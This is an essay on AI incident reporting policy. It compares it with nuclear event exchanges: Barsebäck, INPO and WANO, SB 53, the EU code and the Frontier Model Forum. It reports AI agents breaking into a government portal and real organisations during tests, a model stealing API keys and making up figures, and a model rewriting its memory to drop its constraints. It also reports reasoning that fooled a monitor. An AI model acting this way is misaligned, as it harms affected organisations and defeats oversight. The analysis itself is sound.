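OpenAI probably did not have to report the Medicare break-in under any law then in force. The break-in caused no death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage. California's deception clause is about a developer's own controls, whereas the agent got around the Australian portal's defences. The European code might have applied if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach and the internal agent ran on a model that the code covers. In that case, OpenAI should have reported it to the AI Office in Brussels by 17 August, more than three weeks before anyone wrote to Australia.

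California's reporting thresholds are high by nuclear standards. Three Mile Island, the worst accident in American nuclear power, would only just qualify on property damage, based on the President's Commission's cost estimate. Davis-Besse would fall far short. A legislature might reasonably limit mandatory reports to disasters when companies face fines for not reporting. But an exchange that relied on these reports would contain few precursors. California's deception clause is an exception, since it doesn't require any harm.

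The reports will also contain little detail. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York asks for the same items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and Illinois asks for much the same information. These items don't include the cause or any corrective action, both of which an American nuclear plant must include in its written report. An official could learn from a filing that something went wrong at one company, but not how another company might avoid it.

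### Washington and Beijing

Congress has passed no equivalent of these state laws, and H.R. 9333, the bill McGregor mentions, is only a proposal. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal statute could end California's reporting duty without replacing it.

California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then comply with the federal standards instead, even if it sent California nothing. Federal reporting would suit an international exchange, which needs one national office for the whole country. OpenAI is working on proposed mechanisms for disclosing safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The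 Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

China appears to have no law specifically about incidents at frontier developers, and relies on its rules for networks and online services. Measures that took effect in November 2025 require most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities within four hours. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to report illegal content they discover. If an incident like the Medicare break-in happened in China, the operator of the affected network might have to report it as a cybersecurity incident, but it is less clear that the agent's developer would have to report anything. The reports stay with Chinese authorities unless the government chooses to share something through a diplomatic route, such as the incident channel with the United States announced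 in September 2026.

### Is a frontier developer now a licensee?

None of these laws requires a company to have a licence to train or release a frontier model. Nuclear licensing makes reporting work by providing a complete list of plants, inspections, and penalties that can include closure. A law could provide these without calling anything a licence, so each is worth checking for.

The European Union comes closest. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk or it becomes known that it will, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. These powers resemble a regulator's, but they usually apply only once a model exists. A company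 that has lost the European market can also continue to train and test models elsewhere, and it was during internal tests that the Medicare agent went unnoticed.

The American state laws offer less. Illinois requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and renew it every year, which gives the state a register of sorts. California's SB 53 creates no inspectors, and the state depends on information from inside the company. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities. These staff can also raise concerns anonymously within the company, which must update them monthly on its response. These protections and reporting channels resemble the NRC's allegation programme, but the NRC also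 carries out thousands of hours of inspection.

SB 53's fines are small for the companies that face them. The law defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. New York may be tougher, because its Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could in principle require developers to report causes and near misses, which the statutes leave out.

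The company therefore decides for itself whether it must report an incident. OpenAI has an internal response plan that deliberately defines safety incidents broadly. Its staff investigate each one and then analyse whether the law requires a report. Nuclear plants also decide first whether an event is reportable, but an inspector may later disagree. OpenAI's internal record of incidents is probably much closer to what an international database would need than any report California will receive, but SB 53 gives no Californian official the right to read it.

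### Can the authority send a report abroad?

SB 53 probably does not let California share incident reports directly with a foreign government. It lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. Before sending a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A report about harm in Australia could still reach Australia through Washington, but SB 53 does not require California to send the report to Washington and does not address Washington passing it on.

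Confidentiality need not prevent governments from sharing incident reports. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and Illinois exempts certain reports from disclosure. If the law allowed it, an official in another country could therefore receive a report in confidence, as nuclear regulators do. Other governments will probably get a yearly summary instead. From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. This is roughly equivalent to the nuclear agencies' Blue Books, but without the closed database that those books summarise.

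California can receive information about AI incidents more easily than it can share it. Its Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from members of the public as well as developers, and the law does not restrict this to residents, so an Australian official could presumably file one. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so it might never review the official's report.

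The AI Act allows more sharing. Its confidentiality rules, in Article 78, cover incident reports from providers of general-purpose models. Under these rules, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union where necessary, if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The European Union could therefore join a restricted exchange under existing law once it had signed such arrangements with the other members. Many of the leading developers are in the United States, but before it could join, Congress or a federal agency would have to decide who receives the reports and may share them.

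### What OpenAI publishes, and what it holds back

OpenAI has started to publish incidents itself. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September 2026, six days after the email to Australia. It defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish.

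OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more technical review within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including ones where it may have to notify a third party, have no fixed limit. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the company puts the Hugging Face attack in this last group. The Medicare break-in would presumably belong there too. OpenAI has therefore set no deadline for publishing the incidents that matter most to other governments.

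For all other incidents, the framework covers much more than the law does. An incident can qualify even if it harmed nobody and was not part of a pattern, and it can come from any stage between development and deployment, according to The Standard (2026). The six reports that OpenAI released with the framework are mostly of this kind. In one case, a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys, the codes that let software use an online service, and used them without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. In another, agents that had to work with local files passed files to one another through a public hosting site. An unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. Under the framework, a published report should explain what happened,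 any harm, and how the company discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. These incidents are precursors, and the reports on them contain more information that an engineer could use than California's form collects.

Publication has one large advantage over a restricted channel: everyone can read the report. Another developer whose agents share files can check for the same behaviour the next day, without waiting for one government to write to another. A country that has no coordinator, or has never joined an exchange, gets the same information as the United States. Outsiders can also contradict the company. OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and OpenAI knew but said nothing publicly until after Reuters had reported it. The company had acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into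 the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties reported them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. In a closed system, a few officials would have had to spot such omissions with less information.

The Medicare case shows what a restricted channel could add. OpenAI had known about the break-in for five weeks when it released its six reports, none of which covered it. Leaving it out was defensible, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before and a public account might have helped someone else exploit it. But officials in Singapore or Britain could have used a confidential warning in August that an agent had got into a government portal through its public reporting page. They could also have asked OpenAI follow-up questions and learned which organisation was affected. In public,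 OpenAI names an affected organisation only if it agrees, and otherwise gives a general account.

A restricted channel would not by itself stop companies from reporting selectively. OpenAI says it kept quiet about the wiki because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already disclosed. A company could give a regulator the same reason for not reporting, and under the European code it might be right, since The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. Companies do not yet have a clear duty to report the most interesting AI incidents, and there is not yet anyone to inspect them.

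## The same fault at several sites: Barsebäck in 1992 and the AI test breaches of 2026

An event report is worth sending abroad if the same fault may exist there. One of the clearest examples came in 1992, when a weakness in the emergency cooling at Barsebäck, a plant in southern Sweden, turned out to affect reactors in several countries. In 2026 AI models from four companies broke into real organisations during security tests, and those breaches also had a common source. Comparing the two cases can help test the claims that AI lacks nuclear power's shared designs and physical failures.

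### Ten hours on paper, one hour in practice

After a pipe breaks in a reactor, emergency pumps draw water from a pool at the bottom of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and send it back to cool the core. The escaping steam tears insulation off nearby pipes, and water carries some of it down into the pool. Large metal sieves called strainers keep this debris out of the pumps. If too much debris settles on a strainer, the pump behind it doesn't get enough water.

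On 28 July 1992 the utility Sydkraft was restarting Barsebäck 2 after its annual shutdown. In this boiling-water reactor, the cooling water boils and drives the turbine as steam. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-71* (1992), a leaking pilot valve caused a safety valve to open while the reactor was at 1 or 2 percent power, and steam blew straight into the containment, although no pipe had broken. The steam dislodged about 200 kilograms of mineral wool, and roughly half of that washed into the pool that supplied the emergency pumps. The pumps had started automatically and were drawing water through two of the five strainers, and the wool partly blocked both. After about an hour one pump showed signs of cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form because the pressure at the inlet is too low. The operators reversed the flow to wash the strainers and shut the reactor down without further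 trouble.

Sydkraft had concluded in its safety analysis that nobody would need to wash the strainers during the first ten hours of an accident. In the 1992 incident, they began to clog after about an hour, with the reactor at very low power. The Swedish regulator, SKI, thought that a large pipe break at full power could block them even faster, perhaps within 20 minutes. In a statement reposted by Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, SKI said that operators would then have too little time to wash them reliably.

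The operators at Barsebäck could wash the strainers because people had worried about clogging before. According to *The CSNI/PWG-1 international task group on ECCS reliability*, a conference paper about an NEA working group, Swedish owners had judged their emergency cooling by American guidance from 1974. European experiments in the late 1970s indicated that this guidance was inadequate. The owners of the older Swedish plants installed gauges to measure the pressure drop across the strainers and equipment to reverse the flow. When the Americans revised the guidance in 1985, the owners considered these additions enough to comply. Regulators and the industry internationally then regarded the clogging problem as resolved.

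The experimental results had been available for more than a decade, but nobody was persuaded to fit bigger strainers until a real event occurred. This is a good reason to report events that hurt nobody, since people can dismiss a laboratory result as too pessimistic much more easily than a real blockage at a plant.

### Who shared the fault, and what they did about it

SKI found the same weakness in Sweden's five oldest boiling-water reactors: Barsebäck 1 and 2, Ringhals 1, and Oskarshamn 1 and 2. It barred the owners from running them until they could show that the emergency cooling would work with large amounts of debris in the water. Four of the five were already shut down for refuelling. Sydkraft had announced the day before that it would take Barsebäck 2 out of service, which suggests that the reactor had restarted after the July event.

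On 30 September, 64 days after the event, the NRC wrote to all holders of American reactor licences. It asked them to consider whether the problem applied to their plants but required no action. It also said it was reconsidering its earlier conclusion, based on a 1984 study, that the risk of clogging did not justify modifying American plants. In May 1993, after glass fibres had clogged strainers at the Perry plant in Ohio, the NRC went further and asked plant operators to identify temporary sources of fibrous material inside the containment, such as air filters. Its officials may have taken the American event more seriously than the Swedish one, or they may have gone further because they had had seven more months to study the problem.

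It is unclear how the news first reached regulators outside Sweden. The event met the IRS criteria, but SKI had also announced its decision publicly, so a restricted report was at most one of several ways they could have learned of it. Barsebäck is therefore good evidence that a warning about a generic fault can be useful in other countries, but it does little to show that the IRS was needed to deliver that warning.

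Each country's response depended on its plants. According to abstracts that the OECD published from a 2004 workshop, Switzerland quickly decided to enlarge the strainers at all its boiling-water reactors by the end of 1993. The new strainers had 7 to 30 times the flow area of the old ones, and the Swiss regulator closed the issue in 1994. Canada's regulator required utilities to review their strainers and correct any deficiencies, which led to a long test programme and a new finned design. German experts concluded that their Siemens pressurised-water reactors needed no major modification. Those plants had insulation in strong cassettes and no containment sprays to wash debris down.

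The problem took much longer to deal with at pressurised-water reactors in other countries. France had 58, designed to the revised American guidance, and its experts did not finish a general review of the literature until November 2000. The NRC opened a separate investigation of pressurised-water reactors in 1997. At the time of the 2004 workshop, many American owners had only begun to work out how much the problem mattered at their plants. The NRC later published a report on how each plant had responded to a bulletin from 2003 and a letter from 2004.

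NEA's *Updated Knowledge Base for Long Term Core Cooling Reliability* (2013) confirms that the guidance had been inadequate and that several countries made substantial modifications. By 2013 some of them considered the issue closed, but the modifications had also raised new questions. A strainer that catches more debris protects the fuel but makes it harder for the pump to draw water. Sweden's present regulator, SSM, was still examining a side effect of the larger strainers almost thirty years after the event, in *Fibre Clogging in Nuclear Power Plants* (2020).

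The fix therefore took about two years in Switzerland and more than ten in the United States, while the warning reached every American plant in about two months. A faster exchange of reports would have saved very little of that time.

### Four developers and one contractor

AI developers use exercises to test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks. In each exercise, the model has to break into an invented company's computers on a sealed network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, one of the outside firms that build some of these exercises, mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, although the models were told they had no internet access. Some of the models searched the internet for their target and entered the systems of real organisations.

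Anthropic was the first to find out, through a review of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models that it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. In the one it considered most serious in its impact, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code that a model had released ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July.

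Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar breach on 29 July. OpenAI had published an account by 5 August, when the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted from it. Meta confirmed its own case that week, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported it on the 10th. Google's case was the last to become public. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

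| Developer | When the breaches happened | When the developer learned of them | When the public did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August | By 10 September |
| OpenAI | Probably May | 29 July | By 5 August |
| Meta | Probably May | Late July | By 7 August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

Constantin dates all the breaches to May, but Anthropic's account contradicts this for at least some of its own breaches, so the dates for OpenAI and Meta are uncertain too.

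The evidence that all of these tests ran with Irregular is strong. Anthropic names the firm in connection with its first three incidents and later stated that the same partner had built the fourth test. OpenAI also names Irregular, and Meta has confirmed its involvement. For Google, the evidence is Irregular's confirmation that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue. Irregular has been less open about how many breaches there were. Its postmortem, published on 14 August, gave no total, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

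Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. The models that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test environment that really was closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorised actions online.

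### Could an early restricted report have warned the others?

A report in January could have warned other developers. If Anthropic had noticed the first breach within days, and the United States had sent other governments a short report within a month, as the old OECD rules for nuclear events required, those governments would have had it by early March, before any of the other breaches with a known date. The report would not have needed much detail. A developer that learned a contractor's supposedly sealed test network was connected to the internet could have checked its own tests and stopped them if necessary.

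But, as with the Medicare portal, nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic and Irregular both missed the open connection for about six months, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything either. Anthropic now thinks that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs while they ran would have exposed the problem sooner.

By the time Anthropic noticed, it was too late for a restricted report to prevent any of the breaches in the table. Irregular was also faster than governments would have been. It heard from Anthropic on a Monday and told OpenAI that Wednesday, whereas the IAEA may spend a month reviewing a nuclear report before posting it.

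However, Irregular was warning only its own clients. Other contractors, developers that tested elsewhere and foreign governments had to wait for someone to publish. When Martin asked in August whether the flaw had affected any other clients, Irregular declined to answer. An official with access to a restricted exchange could have asked for a list of clients and affected organisations and passed the warning to their governments. Google could also have reported its case confidentially in July, seven weeks before confirming it publicly.

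This advantage is real but fairly small, because Anthropic's public post on 30 July already contained the main lesson and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Anthropic's own search was prompted by a public post, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. That account described a different fault, but two days later Anthropic was searching its records. A restricted report would have had to pass through two governments and reach the right people at Anthropic just as quickly.

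### Copies of a model are more alike than any two reactors

Even reactors of the same type differ in insulation, strainers and containment layout. The NEA concluded that these differences made it impossible to specify one solution for every plant. Each country had to work out whether the Swedish event applied to its own reactors.

Copies of an AI model are identical, so there is no need to compare drawings to see whether they share a fault. But a company that uses Claude over the internet can't retrain it the way a plant owner can replace a strainer. Usually only the developer can correct the model, and the developer already knows about the fault. A foreign government therefore seems to have little reason to want the report.

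The argument holds for some faults, but not for this one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google built their models separately, and their tests failed in the same way because they had hired the same contractor. Barsebäck was also partly a case of shared practice. Swedish boiling-water reactors and French pressurised-water reactors have very different designs, but their engineers had relied on the same series of American guidance. AI developers also share cloud providers, software libraries and standard tests. An incident database might well find more generic faults in these than in the models themselves.

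Identical models can also behave differently in different setups. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it adds to released models. It later found that one of those safeguards, a filter for cyberattacks, would have blocked the first three incidents it disclosed. A model's users also decide which files, accounts and networks it can reach. They can reduce the danger from a faulty model even if they can't repair it, just as a plant can reduce the danger from a small strainer by changing its insulation.

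The developer's correction also does not always remove the fault. Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had released the harmful code, and found that the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. For two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was roughly 30 percent. That is a large improvement, but a government whose hospitals use the newer models would still want to know that the fault remains.

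Models with published weights are an exception to the rule that only the developer can make the correction. Anybody can download and run a copy. The developer can release a better version but can't make anyone install it. This is much closer to the case of the strainers, because many owners each have to make the change, and a warning from their own governments could be useful to all of them.

### What a foreign government can do with the report

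Regulators outside Sweden could act on the news from Barsebäck without Sydkraft's help, because the strainers that concerned them were in their own countries and belonged to companies they licensed. A government that receives an AI report has fewer options, which depend on where the fault is.

| Where the fault is | Who can correct it | What a foreign government can do |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor's strainers | The owner of each plant | Order an inspection, a modification or a shutdown |
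| A contractor's test network | The contractor | Ask testers in its own country to check their networks |
| An AI model that runs on the developer's computers | The developer | Question the developer, warn users, restrict official use |
| A downloaded copy of a model | Whoever runs the copy | Advise users to change or replace it |
| The access that users give a model | The users | Advise users, or instruct its own departments |

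Most of the options for AI are only advice. The NRC's first notice about Barsebäck was also advice, but American plant owners knew the agency could follow it with an order. A government without similar powers over AI companies could only hope they followed its advice. Even the European Union's powers would have been of little use in these breaches, since withdrawing Claude from the EU market would not have disconnected Irregular's network from the internet. At least one of the models involved was an internal research model with no customers to protect.

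A government could probably be of most use to the organisations that the models had entered. Even without authority over the developer, it could help them search their records and close the weaknesses if it knew which systems to look at. A nuclear report rarely creates this kind of work. The wool at Barsebäck stayed inside the plant, so foreign regulators only had to ask whether the same thing could happen at home, whereas a government may learn from an AI report of a breach that has already happened in its own country.

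### Inspecting a strainer and rerunning a model

The other supposed advantage of nuclear power is that its failures are physical, so an engineer can examine the broken part. At Barsebäck, the mineral wool on the strainers made it easy to establish what had happened. Predicting when another plant's strainers would clog was much harder, and after two decades engineers still could not do it by calculation alone. The NRC stopped accepting its own standard formula for the pressure drop across a clogged strainer as a way of qualifying new designs. The NEA's experts recommended that each plant test with the mixture of debris it would expect. They also found that chemical reactions between the water and materials in the containment could produce solids that are extremely difficult to predict from first principles.

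A developer investigating an AI failure can restart the model from any point in a recorded test, which nobody can do with a team of reactor operators, but the model may act differently the second time. In July Anthropic reported that its internal research model had stopped attacking a company once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might behave better. When it later reran the model from points in the same test, the model usually continued the attack, and Anthropic conceded that the original outcome might have been luck.

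Other developers would have drawn the wrong lesson from a report based on the original run alone. An AI report should state how many times the developer reran the model and how often the behaviour came back. Knowing what changed the result would help even more. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. It mentioned possible harm more often when Anthropic made the evidence clearer, but it backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

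The reasoning that these models write as they work can also mislead investigators. In its first account, Anthropic treated the breaches as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The company withdrew that judgement in September. It now thinks that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs from what they wrote. The written reasoning was no more reliable than the valve light at Three Mile Island. It also misled one of Anthropic's new automated monitors, which failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

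A short notice followed by a fuller account would have suited this investigation too. Anthropic published its first account a week after it began investigating and corrected it within about six weeks. It still has no complete explanation. Its researchers searched the training data but found no single cause of the biased reasoning. They had seen milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier models, but reassessed how much damage it could do only after the breaches. The clogging experiments of the 1970s had a similar history.

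Reproducing an AI failure is probably harder for outsiders than for developers. A Canadian engineer can build a rig and test Canadian insulation on it, but a Canadian official can't rerun an unreleased model that belongs to an American company. Even Anthropic is cautious about its own recreation, because it does not run on the real internet, where the original breaches took place. Independent investigators could examine the original incidents instead. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend at least eight weeks investigating the four incidents, with wide access to its records and staff. If a government could rely on such an investigation, it might not need to rerun the model.

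### Most nuclear reports are partly about people

The IRS also covers failures that are not purely physical. Of the 246 reports that countries filed from 2015 to 2017, 153, or 62 percent, involved human performance, a category that NEA and IAEA define as events that human error or behaviour caused or made worse. The number had been steady at about 50 a year for a decade. A report in this category could also fall under management and oversight, another of the three main categories. Only one of the 63 reports about design and modification concerned software.

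These figures show that countries regularly exchange reports about human mistakes, which can't be physically examined the way a broken part can. Other plants may still learn from a step that a maintenance crew skipped, even though nobody can recreate the crew's exact state of mind. The figures don't show that people cause 62 percent of nuclear failures, because they cover only the events that countries chose to report, and an investigator who looks hard enough can find a human mistake behind almost anything.

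The breaches at Irregular would fit easily into these categories. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the contractor, and the IRS definition of human performance includes misunderstood instructions. Problems with the control of contractors appeared 21 times in the human performance reports, and NEA and IAEA list contractor oversight as an area that still needs improvement. They also advise plants that find poor maintenance on one piece of equipment to inspect all identical equipment as soon as possible, and not to limit their search for similar events to the recent past. Anthropic did much the same after the fourth incident turned up, when it widened its search to 481 million records, which included many kinds of test and training run besides the cybersecurity tests. It found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

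Reports about people tend to produce vague lessons. NEA and IAEA advise operators to "develop and maintain a questioning attitude", but few plants could prove that they had done so. Barsebäck gave other plants a more definite task, because they could measure their strainers and find out what their insulation was made of. An AI report could easily end by recommending closer supervision of contractors, which developers would accept without changing what they do. The breaches of 2026 support more specific advice. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases, an invented target had the same name as a real organisation's website. A developer can check for that, and for an open internet connection, before it starts the next test.

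## Sharing among operators: the nuclear industry's associations and the Frontier Model Forum

In the test breaches of 2026, the contractor's warning reached OpenAI faster than any report between governments could have. Nuclear operators also warn one another directly, through two associations that were each founded after an accident. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators from around the world set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the explosion at Chernobyl. Six AI companies have a newer and much looser arrangement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. If companies can warn one another well on their own, governments have less reason to build a database.

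### How INPO and WANO work

INPO staff screen events at nuclear plants for significance and send the rest of the industry those with lessons for other plants, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. INPO also reports on trends across several plants. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place says these reports include recommendations for plants to act on. At Three Mile Island, summaries from other plants went unread, and nobody outside the company knew. INPO sends people to plants, so it can find out if this happens.

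In these visits, called peer reviews, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies watches the plant at work and judges it against INPO's own objectives, which are broader and more demanding than the NRC's rules. If the team finds a serious enough shortfall, INPO writes it up with its causes and works with the plant to correct it.

INPO keeps its reports confidential but can put considerable pressure on a weak plant. Slides on its methods published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe formal follow-up that can go as high as the company's board, changes of leadership, and pressure that can lead to a shutdown. In 2007, INPO's board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. A chief executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face peers who run better ones.

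The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows both the strength and the limits of this pressure. INPO had privately criticised the plant for several years before March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut after learning that operators had slept on duty. Early in 1988 INPO sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

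WANO uses the same methods internationally. Its members exchange event reports and receive review teams from other operators, through regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. No single regulator or insurer backs it, so it relies more on persuasion. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member when the plant's reactors melted down in 2011. WANO's members afterwards agreed to more frequent reviews.

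### Why nuclear companies take part

A common explanation for why nuclear companies help each other is that they don't compete. This was largely true in the United States in 1979. A typical utility had a monopoly in its territory, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania.

That changed from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold, and improved on some measures. Hausman looked at measures such as fires and workers' radiation doses, not at how much companies told each other, so they may have become more guarded without her data showing it. But INPO kept operating, so competition evidently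 did not make it unworkable.

Competition between power plants is unusually mild, though, because they all sell the same product and buyers don't choose a plant for how it is maintained. A company that shares a lesson may help a rival's plant run for a few more days a year, which does the company little harm. AI developers compete on what their models can do, and explaining why a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it.

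Nuclear companies also suffer for each other's accidents. Three Mile Island halted nuclear development in the United States, according to Claims Journal (2010), and the head of the industry's policy organisation credited INPO with stopping any one company from hurting the rest. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the owner's insurance covers, the owners of all the other American reactors have to contribute. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that the owners realised this after Three Mile Island and founded INPO to protect themselves.

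Shared liability is a doubtful explanation for why companies set up INPO in 1979. Each reactor's share was then at most $5 million per accident, and the other owners never had to pay anything for Three Mile Island. They probably had more to fear from public opposition and a stricter regulator. Shared liability better explains why companies stay in INPO, because Congress raised the maximum share more than tenfold in 1988.

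Insurance seems to matter more. The CSIS slides note that a plant's INPO rating affects its insurance premium, and Devanney thinks an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. Even soon after Three Mile Island, a sense of shared danger was not enough to make every company cooperate. According to the slides, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

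The regulator's contribution is harder to judge. Claims Journal attributed INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and to private but very critical reviews, rather than to federal authority or penalties. Industry leaders would naturally prefer that explanation, and Peach Bottom counts against it. American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent in the years before 2010, but the NRC's rules, the owners and the equipment had all changed in between, so the improvement is hard to credit to any one cause.

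AI developers have some of these reasons to cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face was a wake-up call for the whole industry, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and within two months Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on all developers to slow down. Some of the companies also own stakes in others. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. But a developer can also gain customers from a rival's embarrassment, at least until it is bad enough to bring in new rules for everyone.

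There is little sign yet of an insurer that could play the role insurers play in nuclear power. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, found that a shortage of data was still hindering the pricing of insurance against cyberattacks, a much older risk than rogue AI agents. They also noted that one firm's security affects others, and recommended learning from near misses, as the nuclear industry does. An insurer would need a good record of AI incidents before it could reward careful developers with lower premiums, so insurance is more likely to follow an incident database than to lead to one.

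### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, and Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members in testimony to Congress in June. All the members at the time signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

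- Flaws in a model that compromise its safety, security or intended functions. Examples include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, or tampering with what it learns from.
- Threats from people who try to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including who they are and how they go about it.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

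The members also agreed on what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security. A company may use a rival's report to fix its own weaknesses, improve its tests or prepare for a similar incident, but not to build a better product. The Forum describes legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law. A comment on a discussion site, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the Forum has not published the agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how it would be enforced.

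The Forum resembles INPO's event network more than INPO as a whole. The published descriptions of its information-sharing agreement include no visits to members, no ratings and no way to press a company that does not report. A member can receive everyone else's reports and send none without the public knowing.

### What the public can see of it

The Forum says that the agreement works. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum also helped researchers at other companies hear about several of Anthropic's jailbreak findings and OpenAI's reports on misuse. These claims are plausible, but there are no figures or detailed cases to check them against. The nuclear agencies publish how many reports countries file each year, and the Forum could publish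 similar counts without revealing secrets.

The best outside evidence of sharing through the Forum concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another developer's model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese companies doing this without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, and OpenAI confirmed its part. US officials estimated that the practice cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. This shows that rivals will share information about an outsider who is taking money from all of them, but it is weaker evidence that they will share their own mistakes.

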